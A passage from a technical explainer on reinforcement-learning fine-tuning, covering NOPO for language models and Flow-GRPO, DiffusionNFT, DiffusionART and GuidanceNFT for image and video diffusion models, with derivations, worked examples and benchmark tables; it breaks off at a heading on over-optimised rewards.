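(accepted share of the group) · (2/τ) · log(1 + R^τ),

where R is measured against a frozen reference model and τ sets how sharply the penalty fades. The push on the log-probability, before the group weight, is 2R^τ/(1 + R^τ), which equals 1 at R = 1 and approaches zero as the answer becomes rare. In the running example with two accepted answers out of eight, the group weight is 0.25, so each rejected answer gets a coefficient of −0.25 at the start. Dr. GRPO gives it the same coefficient, so NOPO's first step is that of Dr. GRPO with the accepted answers deleted.

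The group weight uses the accepted answers only as a rough sign that the model can answer the question. If the checker rejected every answer, the weight is zero and the group has no effect. This avoids moving probability from one wrong answer to another, as the penalties did in the logic puzzles above. Removing the weight made the results worse.

Xu, He and colleagues averaged pass@16 over five benchmarks: three of programming, one of logic puzzles and one of maths. NOPO raised this average from 46.9% to 52.9% for Qwen3-4B and from 44.9% to 52.1% for Qwen3-8B, while GRPO reached 48.9% and 48.3%. NOPO came first on every combination of model and benchmark except olympiad maths with the 8B model, where it came second. There the checker caught only 9% of the wrong answers, so NOPO had little to learn from.

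The choice of pass@16 is important, because GRPO wins on a single try:

| Qwen3-4B on CodeContests | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@512 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 25.0 | 41.2 | 51.1 |
| GRPO | 37.2 | 43.8 | 48.5 |
| NOPO | 26.9 | 50.5 | 67.0 |

Although the checker accepted wrong programs, GRPO greatly improved the model's first-try accuracy (pass@1), while NOPO hardly changed it. On LiveCodeBench, another programming benchmark, NOPO's pass@1 was slightly below the starting model's. NOPO is the better choice for someone who can sample many programs and recognise a correct one, but an unreliable checker makes recognising one harder. Before training, about four in five accepted programs were correct on CodeContests, so the checker would help somewhat in choosing one, but on TACO only about one in three were correct.

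### The models behind the evidence

Most of these results come from Qwen models answering maths questions, where almost any training improves their scores. Wu and colleagues rewarded answers at random and still raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH500 from 40.8% to 57.5%, more than half the gain they got with correct rewards. The same random rewards lowered Llama's score from 32.5% to 26.8%. Qwen2.5-7B had probably also seen some of the test questions. Given the first 60% of a MATH500 question, it reproduced the rest word for word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for Llama.

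Wu and colleagues doubt that this leakage explains the success of training on rejected answers alone. Such training also improved Llama by 6.8 points on a set of reasoning problems that neither model could complete from memory. Leakage cannot easily explain a difference between two losses applied to the same model. But when even random rewards help, a gap of a few points between methods may reflect how quickly each one brings out abilities the model already has. Chaudhry's counting problems are a stricter test, since a random reward lowered accuracy on them from 67.3% to 47.7%, though in a single run.

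Chen and colleagues tested NFT only on Qwen2.5 models. The studies that train on only one kind of answer also cover Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 models with at most 8 billion parameters. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* includes newer models, using GRPO to train Gemma4-E4B to call software functions and Qwen3.5-9B to serve retail customers.

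## The supervised loss for diffusion and flow models

A language model computes a probability for every token it generates, so NFT gets its likelihood ratios with almost no extra computation. Most image and video generators have no quick way to compute the probability of a finished output. DiffusionNFT, which Zheng and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, therefore replaces the log-likelihood with the regression loss that these generators already use in pretraining. As in NFT, the network being trained also defines the model of the failures.

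### From noise to image

A diffusion model turns random noise into an image in many small steps. Developers train it by adding noise to clean images and having the network predict how to remove it. *Rectified flow*, a common version, mixes image and noise along a straight line:

x_t = (1 − t) · x_0 + t · ε.

Here x_0 is the clean image as a list of numbers, and ε is a list of random numbers of the same length. The noise level t runs from 0 (clean image) to 1 (pure noise). As t rises, the mixture of x_0 and ε changes at the constant rate u = ε − x_0, called the sample's *velocity*.

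The network receives the noisy input x_t, the noise level and the prompt, and outputs a predicted velocity v. Training minimises the squared error ‖v − u‖² between this prediction and the target velocity u, averaged over images, noise and noise levels. This method is called *flow matching*.

If an "image" is the single number x_0 = 3 and the noise is ε = −1, then at t = 0.5 the noisy input is 1 and the velocity u is −4. Stepping back from t = 0.5 to t = 0 gives 1 − 0.5 × (−4) = 3, the clean value. A real network cannot do this in one step, because many images could have produced the same noisy input. Squared error is smallest when the prediction equals the average, so the network learns the average of u over all these images. A single step along that average would end at a blurred mixture of them.

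The sampler therefore takes a short step of length h, x_(t−h) = x_t − h · v, then runs the network again at the new point and repeats. This solves an ordinary differential equation (ODE), so developers can use any standard ODE solver. SD3.5-Medium, the open 2.5-billion-parameter image model that most experiments below use, takes 40 steps by default.

Most image models also need *classifier-free guidance* (CFG) to follow a prompt well. At each step the sampler runs the network twice, with and without the prompt, and extrapolates from one result through the other:

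guided v = v_without + w · (v_with − v_without), with w above 1.

Guidance roughly doubles the computation needed for sampling, but it greatly improves the results. Zheng and colleagues found that it raised SD3.5-Medium's GenEval score from 0.24 to 0.63 and its accuracy at rendering written text from 0.12 to 0.59.

### Policy gradient with noisy sampling steps

Policy-gradient methods need log π, the log-probability of each output. Computing it for a flow model means solving the ODE and tracking how much it stretches or compresses space along the way, which takes a lot of compute. Methods that need less compute give only a bound on log π. Ordinary sampling is also deterministic after the initial noise, so it has no later random steps that training could make more or less likely.

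Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, solved both problems by making the steps random. They treat each denoising step as a decision, much like a token in a language model, and only the finished image earns a reward. One step becomes

x_(t−h) = x_t − h · v − (σ²h / 2t) · ε̂ + σ√h · (fresh noise),

where ε̂ = x_t + (1 − t) · v is the network's estimate of the noise in x_t, and σ sets the amount of randomness. As *Neighbor GRPO* (2025) points out, this is the ordinary step, minus some of the estimated noise, plus new noise. For small steps the two changes balance, so the noisy inputs at each level keep the distribution they had under ordinary sampling. With the settings of Liu and colleagues, a step of 0.1 from t = 0.5 removes about 5% of the estimated noise and adds fresh noise with a standard deviation of 0.22.

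Given x_t, the next input now follows a normal distribution with a known mean and variance. Its log-probability is a squared distance from the mean, up to a constant, so GRPO's ratios, clipping and advantages still apply. Every step uses the advantage of the finished image.

Flow-GRPO raised SD3.5-Medium's score from 0.63 to 0.95 on GenEval and from 0.59 to 0.92 on text rendering. Sampling with 10 steps instead of 40 during training made training more than four times faster without lowering the final reward. Too little randomness slowed learning, and too much ruined the images. Without a penalty for moving away from the original model, GenEval still reached 0.95, but DeQA, an automatic measure of image quality, fell from 4.07 to 2.77. With the penalty, DeQA was 4.01.

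Zheng and colleagues object that this approach ties training to a noisy first-order sampler, requires storing every intermediate input, and usually involves training with guidance, which complicates the optimisation. They also work out that, on-policy, Flow-GRPO pushes the predicted velocity against each step's fresh noise, in proportion to the image's advantage. This makes the step more likely to go the way the noise took it. On average, the push estimates the slope of the reward, but its variance is high because one draw of noise among ten explains little of why an image shows the right number of dogs. Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of credit assignment in *DiffusionART*.

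### Three velocities on one line

DiffusionNFT leaves the sampler alone. It takes finished images, adds noise to them as in pretraining, and trains by regression.

Consider one noisy input x_t and all the old policy's images that could lie behind it. Some are successes and some are failures. The *state success probability*, α, is the expected success probability r of these images. The old velocity is an average over all of them, so it splits into the average over the successes, v₊, and the average over the failures, v₋:

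v_old = α · v₊ + (1 − α) · v₋.

This is the mixture identity from earlier sections, applied at a single noisy input. Pure noise contains no information about the final image, so α equals the success rate r̄. As the noise decreases, α approaches the r of the emerging image. The exact token-by-token version of NFT also needs a success probability at every position, but NFT uses r̄ instead.

The identity places the three velocities on one line, with v_old between the other two. The improvement direction is

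Δ = α · (v₊ − v_old) = (1 − α) · (v_old − v₋).

Suppose α = 0.3, v₊ = 2 and v₋ = −1. Then v_old = 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1, and Δ = 0.3 × 2.1 = 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63.

Δ equals −t/(1 − t) times the gradient of α with respect to x_t. The sampler subtracts the velocity at each step, so adding a small positive multiple of Δ to the velocity shifts the step towards noisy inputs that more often end in success.

### Mirrored velocities

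A developer could train two networks, one on successes and one on failures, and compute Δ from the difference. DiffusionNFT avoids the second network by defining an implicit positive velocity and an implicit negative velocity in terms of the trained velocity v and the old one:

v_pos = v_old + β · (v − v_old)

v_neg = v_old − β · (v − v_old)

They lie at equal distances on opposite sides of v_old, and the mixing coefficient β sets how far. The loss fits v_pos to the good samples and v_neg to the bad ones:

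L = r · ‖v_pos − u‖² + (1 − r) · ‖v_neg − u‖².

To find the optimum at one noisy input, let d = v − v_old. Averaged over the images behind the input, the first term is smallest when β · d = v₊ − v_old, which is 2.1 in the example. The second is smallest when β · d = v_old − v₋, which is 0.9. The terms have weights α and 1 − α, so the best compromise is

β · d = α · (v₊ − v_old) + (1 − α) · (v_old − v₋) = 2Δ,

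and the trained velocity settles at v_old + (2/β) · Δ. In the example, 2Δ is 1.26, so the optimum is 1.16 at β = 1, exactly 2 at β = 0.6, and 12.5 at β = 0.1.

For language models with 0/1 rewards, the positive policy minimises both terms of the NFT loss, but the two terms of the diffusion loss have different minimisers unless α is 1/2. At β = 1 in the example, v_pos settles at 1.16 and v_neg at −1.36, whereas the true velocities are 2 and −1. v₊ would minimise both terms if β were 1 in v_pos and α/(1 − α) in v_neg, but that would require an estimate of α at every noisy input. Mirroring avoids the need for this estimate, and both terms still push in the same direction.

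### What becomes of the improvement guarantee

The positive policy is never worse than the old one, so a method that reaches v₊ everywhere is guaranteed not to lower the expected r. The DiffusionNFT optimum covers 2α/β times the distance from v_old to v₊:

| α | β = 1 | β = 0.6 | β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.33 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.67 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 3 | 18 |

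The trained optimum equals v₊ only where β = 2α. Zheng and colleagues illustrate their guarantee with β = α, but their example uses the formula v_old + Δ/β, which omits the trained optimum's factor of 2. Under either formula, no constant β meets the condition everywhere, because α changes with the prompt, the noise level and the input. *DOHF* (2026) also makes this point, and adds that β cannot vary with the input because DiffusionNFT never estimates α. It considers it reasonable for the step size to depend on α, since a larger step suits inputs where success is likely.

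At β = 1 the mismatch is small. Centring the scores within a group makes the average r about 0.5, so α is also about 0.5 at high noise and the optimum is close to v₊. At β = 0.1 the optimum is far outside the range of the data. In the example it is 12.5, while the average velocities of the successes and failures are 2 and −1.

Another possible guarantee comes from exponential weighting. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, place DiffusionNFT in a family of methods that share one optimal solution, the old policy reweighted by exp(score/T). At any single noise level there is a close link, because v_old + (2/β) · Δ is the velocity that corresponds to the old distribution of noisy inputs multiplied by exp(2α/β). This suggests exponential weighting of r with T = β/2. But the true velocities of that policy multiply each noisy input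 by the average of exp(2r/β), and DiffusionNFT uses the exponential of the average instead. With 0/1 rewards and α = 0.3, the two factors are:

| β | Average of the exponential | Exponential of the average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.07 | 1.06 |
| 1 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| 0.1 | 146 million | 403 |

When β is large, the loss moves the model a small step, towards a policy that is known to be better. When β is small, the target is no longer known to be better, and the optimal velocities at different noise levels do not belong to any one distribution of images. This weakens one of the advantages Zheng and colleagues list, that the trained model always corresponds to a valid noising process. That is true for ordinary regression on u, but generally not for a target that extrapolates beyond u.

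In practice, training never gets near these optima, because the algorithm makes one pass over each batch and then samples new images. A small β acts more like a larger step size than a different endpoint. The evidence for improvement at the settings people use therefore comes from experiments.

The argument also assumes that the network predicts the velocity at a single instant. Some fast generators instead predict the average velocity over an interval, and *MeanFlowNFT* (2026) shows that the guarantee no longer holds when their outputs are used in the same loss.

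### One regression target

The two squared errors can be combined into one. Wan and colleagues expand them and complete the square:

L = β² · ‖v − target‖² + 4r(1 − r) · ‖u − v_old‖²,

target = v_old + ((2r − 1)/β) · (u − v_old).

The last term of L does not depend on the trained network, so DiffusionNFT is ordinary regression to a shifted target. For a sample with u = 3 and v_old = −0.1, the targets are:

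| r | Target at β = 1 | Target at β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 30.9 |
| 0.75 | 1.45 | 15.4 |
| 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 0 | −3.2 | −31.1 |

At β = 1, the target for a perfect sample is its own velocity, as in pretraining. For an average sample, the target is the old velocity, v_old. For a complete failure, it is the sample's velocity reflected through v_old.

A simpler way to use bad samples is to keep u as the target and give the squared error a negative weight. This is the regression version of the reversed log-likelihood, and *Elite-Weighted Supervised Fine-tuning for Goal-Directed Molecular Optimization* (2026) proves that it too has no lower bound. In the paper's experiment with signed weights, the training loss crossed zero and kept falling.

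With many samples, positive weights can offset negative ones. *GeMPO* (2026) explains that the signed loss still has a minimum where the average weight at a noisy input is positive, and is unbounded where the average is negative. In the example, weights of 2r − 1 average 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, so the signed loss is

−0.4v² − 2.6v + constant.

At v_old = −0.1, the signed loss has a slope of −2.52, the same as DiffusionNFT at β = 1, so gradient descent takes the same first step on both. By v = 1.16, the DiffusionNFT slope has shrunk to zero, while the signed loss has steepened to −3.53 and keeps getting steeper as v increases.

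The difference comes from a pull towards the old velocity. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching* (2026) adds this pull to a signed loss as a separate penalty, k · ‖v − v_old‖², and shows that a minimum exists if k plus the average weight stays above zero at every input. In the example, k would have to exceed 0.4. DiffusionNFT's loss already contains the pull. Dividing that loss by β and rearranging gives the signed loss with weights 2r − 1, plus a penalty of strength β − (2r − 1) for each sample. For a complete failure (r = 0), the weight is −1 and the penalty strength is β + 1. The weight and penalty strength always add up to β, so the loss curves upwards equally for good and bad samples. *Reward Score Matching* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes DiffusionNFT as closely related to reward-weighted regression, though it does not fit the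 paper's general formula exactly.

Clipping r to the range from 0 to 1 limits how far away the target can lie. Unlike the language-model version, this loss would stay bounded without clipping, because the weights r and 1 − r sum to one for any value of r.

### The algorithm and its settings

One round of training runs as follows:

1. Generate a group of images for each prompt with the old policy, using any sampler, and keep only the finished images.
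2. Score the images and convert the scores to success probabilities.
3. For each image, take a noise level, draw fresh noise, and compute x_t and u.
4. Run the old and the trained network on x_t, and form v_pos and v_neg.
5. Take a gradient step on the weighted loss.
6. After the last mini-batch, move the old policy part of the way towards the trained one, and discard the images.

Zheng and colleagues trained SD3.5-Medium on 512 × 512 pixel images, without guidance at any stage. They generated the images with a second-order ODE solver, which uses the previous prediction as well as the current one to make each step more accurate. The solver took 10 steps in the single-reward comparisons and 40 in the run with several rewards. In step 3 they used the same noise levels as the solver.

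The update in step 6 is θ_old ← η · θ_old + (1 − η) · θ, where θ_old and θ are the parameters of the old and trained policies. NFT for language models replaces the old policy entirely, which corresponds to η = 0. Zheng and colleagues start near zero and raise η by 0.001 per round up to 0.5, so from about round 500 the old policy moves halfway to the trained one each round. This lag is acceptable because the loss only requires that the images came from the old policy, however far the trained one has moved. For the text reward, which rose within 100 rounds but was unstable, they let η go as high as 0.999.

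The loss also weights noise levels adaptively. The estimate of the clean image is x_t − t · v, and its error is t times the velocity error. The loss divides the squared error of this estimate by its average absolute error, treating the divisor as a constant. The weight on the squared velocity error is therefore t divided by the average absolute velocity error. This gives high noise levels more weight and keeps a few very large errors from dominating. If an implementation divides the two terms of the loss by separate errors, their weights are no longer exactly r and 1 − r, and the single-target form becomes an approximation.

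Keeping an old policy need not take much memory. Zheng and colleagues use LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original network frozen. VeRL-Omni, a training library whose June 2026 documentation covers DiffusionNFT, stores two such sets beside one shared network. It also has an optional penalty for moving away from a reference model; the original loss has no such penalty. Its example trains the Qwen-Image model to render text on four GPUs, with 16 images per prompt.

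### Results on SD3.5-Medium

DiffusionNFT raised the GenEval score from 0.24 to 0.98 in about 1,000 steps. Flow-GRPO, starting from the guided model at 0.63, reached 0.95 in over 5,000 steps. Zheng and colleagues report that, across four tasks with one reward each, DiffusionNFT was 3 to 25 times faster in elapsed time.

The two GenEval runs differ in more than the loss, since only Flow-GRPO used guidance. A fairer comparison starts both methods from the unguided model:

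| Trained on | Flow-GRPO | DiffusionNFT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GenEval | 0.97 after 4,000 steps | 0.98 after 1,000 |
| Text rendering | 0.96 after 1,000 | 0.97 after 150 |
| PickScore | 23.62 after 4,000 | 24.03 after 2,000 |

Flow-GRPO also did well without guidance, and its final scores on the first two tasks are almost the same as DiffusionNFT's. The clear advantage of DiffusionNFT is speed, since Flow-GRPO took two to seven times as many steps.

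Zheng and colleagues then trained one model on five rewards, with β = 0.1. They began with 800 rounds on general prompts, using three of the rewards (PickScore, ClipScore and HPSv2.1), which are learned measures of how well an image matches its prompt and how much people would like it. Later stages kept those three rewards and added the GenEval and text prompts. The last three rows below show learned measures of quality that were not used in training.

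| Measure | SD3.5-Medium, no guidance | SD3.5-Medium, guided | Flow-GRPO on GenEval | Flow-GRPO on text | Flow-GRPO on PickScore | DiffusionNFT on five rewards | SD3.5-Large (8 billion parameters) | FLUX.1-Dev (12 billion parameters) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GenEval | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Text | 0.12 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
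| PickScore | 20.51 | 22.34 | 22.51 | 22.41 | 23.50 | 23.80 | 22.91 | 22.84 |
| ClipScore | 0.237 | 0.285 | 0.293 | 0.290 | 0.280 | 0.293 | 0.289 | 0.295 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.204 | 0.279 | 0.274 | 0.280 | 0.316 | 0.331 | 0.288 | 0.274 |
| Aesthetic | 5.13 | 5.36 | 5.32 | 5.32 | 5.90 | 6.01 | 5.50 | 5.71 |
| ImageReward | −0.58 | 0.85 | 1.06 | 0.95 | 1.29 | 1.49 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| UnifiedReward | 2.02 | 3.03 | 3.18 | 3.15 | 3.37 | 3.49 | 3.25 | 3.27 |

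The trained model beats its guided starting point on every measure, including the three held-out ones. It also beats both larger models on everything except ClipScore, where FLUX.1-Dev is slightly ahead. The comparison with Flow-GRPO is less informative, because each Flow-GRPO model was trained on a single reward. The held-out measures are only partly independent, since they are designed to predict much the same human preferences as the rewards used in training, and the table contains no human ratings.

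Zheng and colleagues interpret guidance as an offline counterpart of their method, with the prompted velocity as the positive and the unprompted velocity as the negative, and conclude that training can replace it. In their single-reward runs, however, training seems to replace guidance only for qualities that the reward measures. The model trained only on GenEval scored 21.92 on PickScore and 0.251 on HPSv2.1, well above the unguided starting model but below the guided one. For the model trained only on text, they switched guidance back on when measuring everything else.

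### Which parts of the method matter

Zheng and colleagues varied each design choice in turn.

Training on images from ODE solvers gave better results than training on images from the noisy sampler that Flow-GRPO needs, especially on PickScore, which is sensitive to leftover noise. The images are used for both training and scoring, so their quality affects both. The second-order solver was slightly better than the first-order one on GenEval and about equal on PickScore.

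Giving more weight to high-noise timesteps made training more stable, while weighting the loss by 1 − t, which favours low noise, led to collapse. The adaptive weighting did at least as well as the best fixed weighting.

Replacing the old policy completely after every round gave the fastest start, then severe instability. Holding η at 0.9 was stable but slow. The rising schedule was a good compromise, though the separate limit for the text reward shows that the schedule needs adjusting from task to task.

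Training was stable with the mixing coefficient β near 1, while β = 0.1 raised the reward faster. The single-target form of the loss suggests why. At the first step, β only scales the gradient, and most optimisers largely cancel this by rescaling gradients. After that, the pull back towards the old velocity, relative to the push from the samples, is proportional to β, so a small β lets the model move further before this pull slows it down.

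Without the negative term, rewards collapsed almost at once. This doesn't follow from the derivation, because with β = 1 the positive term alone has its optimum exactly at v₊, the velocity of the better policy. In language models, by contrast, imitating accepted answers alone provided about 80% of the gain. Wan and colleagues reproduced the collapse and found that training on the negative term alone also fails.

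## Collapse, guidance errors and lost diversity in diffusion training

Both terms of the DiffusionNFT loss push the velocity in the improvement direction Δ, but training on either term alone collapses. Wan and colleagues trace this collapse to an assumption in the mixture identity. The assumption also fails when developers sample with guidance. Other runs avoid collapse and keep a high reward, but their images become nearly identical or lose qualities the reward does not measure.

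### Collapse and the velocity gap

In a typical collapse, the reward climbs for a while, the gradient norm rises sharply, and the reward then falls. Wan and colleagues saw this when they copied the trained model into the old policy after every update, even with both terms in the loss.

Strictly, the mixture identity describes inputs made by adding fresh noise to the old policy's finished images. For each such input, let m be the average sample velocity u over all the images that could lie behind it. Then

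m = α · v₊ + (1 − α) · v₋.

DiffusionNFT uses the old network's prediction, v_old, in place of m. The two agree if the network has learned the exact velocity of some distribution and the sampler follows it without error. *FewStepRL* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) states the same condition for models that generate an image in one to four steps. In practice, networks make errors and samplers take perhaps ten coarse steps. Reward training also moves the network towards velocities that may not belong to any single distribution of images.

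Let e = m − v_old be the *velocity gap*, and measure Δ from m, so that Δ = α · (v₊ − m) = (1 − α) · (m − v₋). At the first step, leaving out a common factor of 2β, the positive term pushes the velocity by

α · (v₊ − v_old) = Δ + α · e,

and the negative term pushes it by

(1 − α) · (v_old − v₋) = Δ − (1 − α) · e.

The total is 2Δ + (2α − 1) · e.

In the one-dimensional example from the previous section, α is 0.3, v₊ is 2, v₋ is −1 and Δ is 0.63. If the network predicts −0.6 where the true average is −0.1, a gap of 0.5, the positive push rises from 0.63 to 0.78 and the negative push falls from 0.63 to 0.28. The two errors partly cancel, so the total falls by 0.2, from 1.26 to 1.06.

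They cancel completely only where α is 1/2. With centred rewards, α is close to 1/2 at high noise but approaches each image's r at low noise, so the gap has a larger effect there.

This argument explains the negative term's failure better than the positive term's. The negative term pushes v_old away from m, so the gap tends to widen each round. The positive term closes the gap, and at β = 1 its optimum is still v₊, whatever v_old is. If it collapses anyway, the likely reason is that m comes from the model's own imperfect images, so each round trains the network to reproduce its sampler's flaws. The algebra proves that the extra term exists, but not that it causes every collapse.

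### Why a slowly updated old policy helps

Zheng and colleagues avoided collapse by letting the old policy lag behind the trained one. Two explanations are possible: the images come from a more slowly changing model, or the loss itself pulls the trained model back. Away from the first step, the average push is

2Δ + (2α − 1) · e − β · d, where d = v − v_old.

The last term is a *restoring pull* towards the old velocity. If each round has one update and the old policy then becomes a complete copy of the trained model, d is zero at every update and the pull never acts. An old policy that lags behind the trained model keeps d above zero. Suppose each round moves the trained model one unit in the same direction, and the old policy keeps a fraction η of its previous parameters. The distance between the two at the start of a round then settles at η/(1 − η) units, which is 1 at η = 0.5, 9 at η =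 0.9 and 999 at η = 0.999. This fits the original ablations, in which a complete copy was unstable and η = 0.9 was stable but slow.

Wan and colleagues tested the two explanations separately. In one run, they still generated images with the lagging policy but replaced v_old with the current prediction in the regression target, which removes the restoring pull. Training still collapsed, so slowly changing images are not enough to prevent collapse. This is unsurprising because the replacement turns the loss into the signed regression from the previous section, which has no minimum wherever α is below 1/2.

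In another run, Wan and colleagues removed the lag but split each batch in two and updated once on each half. The restoring pull is zero at the first update and takes effect at the second. This run did not collapse while they observed it, but it learned 15.2 times more slowly. At the second update, the restoring pull on the predicted velocities was 9.4 times smaller than the push from the rewards, yet its gradient with respect to the parameters was 4.9 times larger. They suggest that the reward pushes from different inputs largely cancel when training adds them up, while the restoring pulls reinforce one another, but they leave a full analysis to later work.

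### DiffusionART

Wan and colleagues' own method, DiffusionART, keeps re-noised images out of the regression target. For each prompt, it computes one direction from the finished images:

G = average of (reward − mean reward) · (image − mean image),

rescaled to a root-mean-square size of 1. With two images, G points from the worse one to the better one. The program also stores the noisy inputs that the sampler visited and the velocities it predicted there. Training then moves each prediction towards v_old − G, with a minus sign because the velocity points from image to noise. Neither u nor m appears in this target, so the velocity gap cannot enter.

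However, G is a cruder direction than Δ, because it is the same for every noisy input belonging to a prompt, while Δ differs from one input to the next. The two are parallel at pure noise if no score is clipped, but need not be later on. In a test on text rendering, DiffusionART with one update per batch learned quickly and then slowly deteriorated, perhaps because these errors accumulate. The full method therefore makes a second update on the other half of the batch, with the same stored targets, which adds a restoring pull. It also skips inputs where the prediction has drifted far and the update would take it further. Because all inputs for a prompt share G, the reward-driven updates cancel less than in DiffusionNFT, and the second update does not slow training much.

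On SD3.5-Medium, DiffusionART learned about as fast as DiffusionNFT with its tuned lag, so the benefit there is mainly that it needs no tuning. The differences were larger on HunyuanVideo-13B, a text-to-video model with 13 billion parameters. Wan and colleagues trained it on three scores from a learned model called VideoReward, with weights of 7 for text alignment, 2 for visual quality and 1 for motion quality:

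| Method | Visual quality | Motion quality | Text alignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 5.20 | 1.94 | 1.12 |
| Flow-GRPO-Fast | 3.15 | 1.87 | 1.67 |
| DanceGRPO | 3.92 | 1.21 | 1.69 |
| DiffusionNFT, no lag | 5.54 | 1.84 | −4.48 |
| DiffusionNFT, lagging old policy | 6.83 | 2.68 | 2.10 |
| DiffusionART | 8.97 | 4.22 | 2.11 |

A single score can hide a collapse. In the run without a lag, visual quality ended above its starting level, but text alignment fell far below its own.

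DiffusionART reached a visual quality of 5.5 after 24 steps and 63 GPU hours, whereas DiffusionNFT with a lag took 273 steps and 1,401 GPU hours. The size of the advantage depends on the rewards. When Wan and colleagues trained only on visual and motion quality, with equal weights, DiffusionART reached a visual quality of 6 in 20 steps and DiffusionNFT in 50. The two methods scored almost equally on text alignment, which had the largest weight in the first comparison. VideoReward supplied both the training rewards and the evaluation scores, so the gains may partly reflect that model's biases.

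### Sampling with guidance

Zheng and colleagues did not use classifier-free guidance, but a developer may still want it for qualities that the reward does not measure. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *GuidanceNFT* that adding it is risky both after training and during it. An SD3.5-Medium model trained to render text scored 0.971 on that task when sampled without guidance and 0.235 with it. When they sampled the training images with guidance, DiffusionNFT collapsed, even though training and later sampling used the same guidance strength.

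The cause is again a gap between m and the velocity in the loss, but here the gap exists even with perfect networks. In an exact example, the prompted outputs follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, the unprompted outputs follow one with standard deviation 2, and the guidance strength is 2. Guided sampling then produces outputs with standard deviation 0.5. At noise level 0.75 and x_t = 1, the loss needs the mean velocity of the re-noised outputs, which is 1.19, but the available velocities are 0.80 (prompted) and 1.91 (guided).

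A large gap can reverse the update. In the running example, with α = 0.3 and β = 1, the intended step is 2Δ = 1.26. Suppose v_old is −4.1 while m is still −0.1, so the old velocity is 4 too low and e = 4. The step becomes

1.26 + (2 × 0.3 − 1) × 4 = −0.34.

Training now moves the velocity in the wrong direction, as it would for any gap above 3.15. In many dimensions, the gap can also turn the update sideways. *GuidanceNFT* defines the gap with the opposite sign, as v_old − m, so its formula has the weight 1 − 2α.

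### Learning the missing velocity

GuidanceNFT estimates m with an auxiliary network, v_aux. In each round, this network trains on the guided images by ordinary flow matching, without reward weights, because the minimum of that loss is m. The program then freezes it and shifts both implicit velocities by the same amount:

v_pos = v_aux + β · (v − v_old)

v_neg = v_aux − β · (v − v_old)

If v_aux equals m, the best step is again 2Δ/β. In the example, the velocity moves from −4.1 to −2.84. The trained model thus keeps its guided starting point and adds the reward-driven step. The developer discards the auxiliary network after training.

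Liu and colleagues compared three choices for the centre of the loss, the velocity around which v_pos and v_neg mirror each other. All three runs trained on GenEval with guided images. They fitted a separate network to each run's images and measured the mean squared difference between its output and the centre at noise level 0.5.

| Centre of the loss | Average reward, first 10 updates | Average reward, last 10 of 100 | Gap at update 50 | Gap at update 100 |
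| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old prompted velocity | 0.325 | 0.095 | 0.156 | 0.219 |
| Old guided velocity | 0.309 | 0.019 | 5.43 | 148 |
| Learned velocity | 0.320 | 0.498 | about 0.008 | about 0.008 |

Larger gaps went with faster collapse. The larger gaps could still be a side effect of collapse, since a collapsing model also produces worse images to fit. Liu and colleagues therefore ran a test on SiT-XL/2, an image model trained on ImageNet, in which every training image came from the frozen starting model. With standard DiffusionNFT, the PickScore reward (divided by 26) rose from 0.725 to 0.747, then fell to 0.714 by update 200. With the learned centre, it rose to 0.784, and a change in the training images cannot explain this difference.

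They also trained with centres part of the way between the learned velocity and the old one. After 100 updates, the GenEval score was 0.817 with the learned centre and fell to 0.757, 0.726 and 0.604 with centres progressively closer to the old velocity. In a related test, adding a little random noise to the learned centre left the gradient direction almost unchanged but lowered GenEval to 0.714, while twice as much noise lowered it only to 0.769. Differences of this size may be chance variation between runs, so the intermediate values should be treated with some caution, although the drop from 0.817 to 0.604 is larger.

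The correction helped most on qualities outside the reward. For models trained only on text rendering, the scores were:

| Model | Guidance when sampling | Text | GenEval | PickScore | ImageReward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | no | 0.113 | 0.283 | 20.69 | −0.59 |
| Before training | yes | 0.532 | 0.636 | 22.38 | 0.82 |
| DiffusionNFT | no | 0.971 | 0.035 | 19.61 | −1.68 |
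| DiffusionNFT | yes | 0.235 | 0.265 | 20.21 | −0.92 |
| GuidanceNFT | yes | 0.974 | 0.488 | 21.83 | 0.43 |

The GenEval score, which was not part of the training reward, was 0.035 after standard DiffusionNFT and 0.488 after GuidanceNFT, still below the starting model's 0.636 with guidance. Compared with that starting model, the GuidanceNFT model is much better at text and somewhat worse at the other measured qualities.

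Liu and colleagues found the same instability in models that learn to output the guided velocity directly, without a separate guidance step during sampling. One of these, a diffusion language model, solved 39.2% of GSM8K maths questions before training. Standard DiffusionNFT raised this to 41.7% at update 200, but it fell to 12.2% by update 400. With the learned centre, the model reached 43.0% at update 500. This is only a small gain over stopping the standard run at its best point, and the main advantage is that the developer does not have to find that point.

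The default version of GuidanceNFT takes 1.73 times as long per update as unguided DiffusionNFT. Fitting the auxiliary network accounts for about half of the extra time, and the rest comes mainly from guided sampling and from evaluating the network during training. Fitting the network at one noise level instead of ten cut the ratio to 1.40 without lowering the reward. With equal training time, this faster version scored 0.950 on GenEval against 0.898 for DiffusionNFT, and the two methods did equally well on text rendering.

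The remedy also applies to few-step generators, which predict an average velocity over an interval. Lin and colleagues found that using this average directly in the DiffusionNFT loss gave a lower best score on GenEval2, a held-out test, than versions adapted to such models. One of their adaptations also fits an auxiliary velocity to the model's own samples.

### Over-optimised rewards

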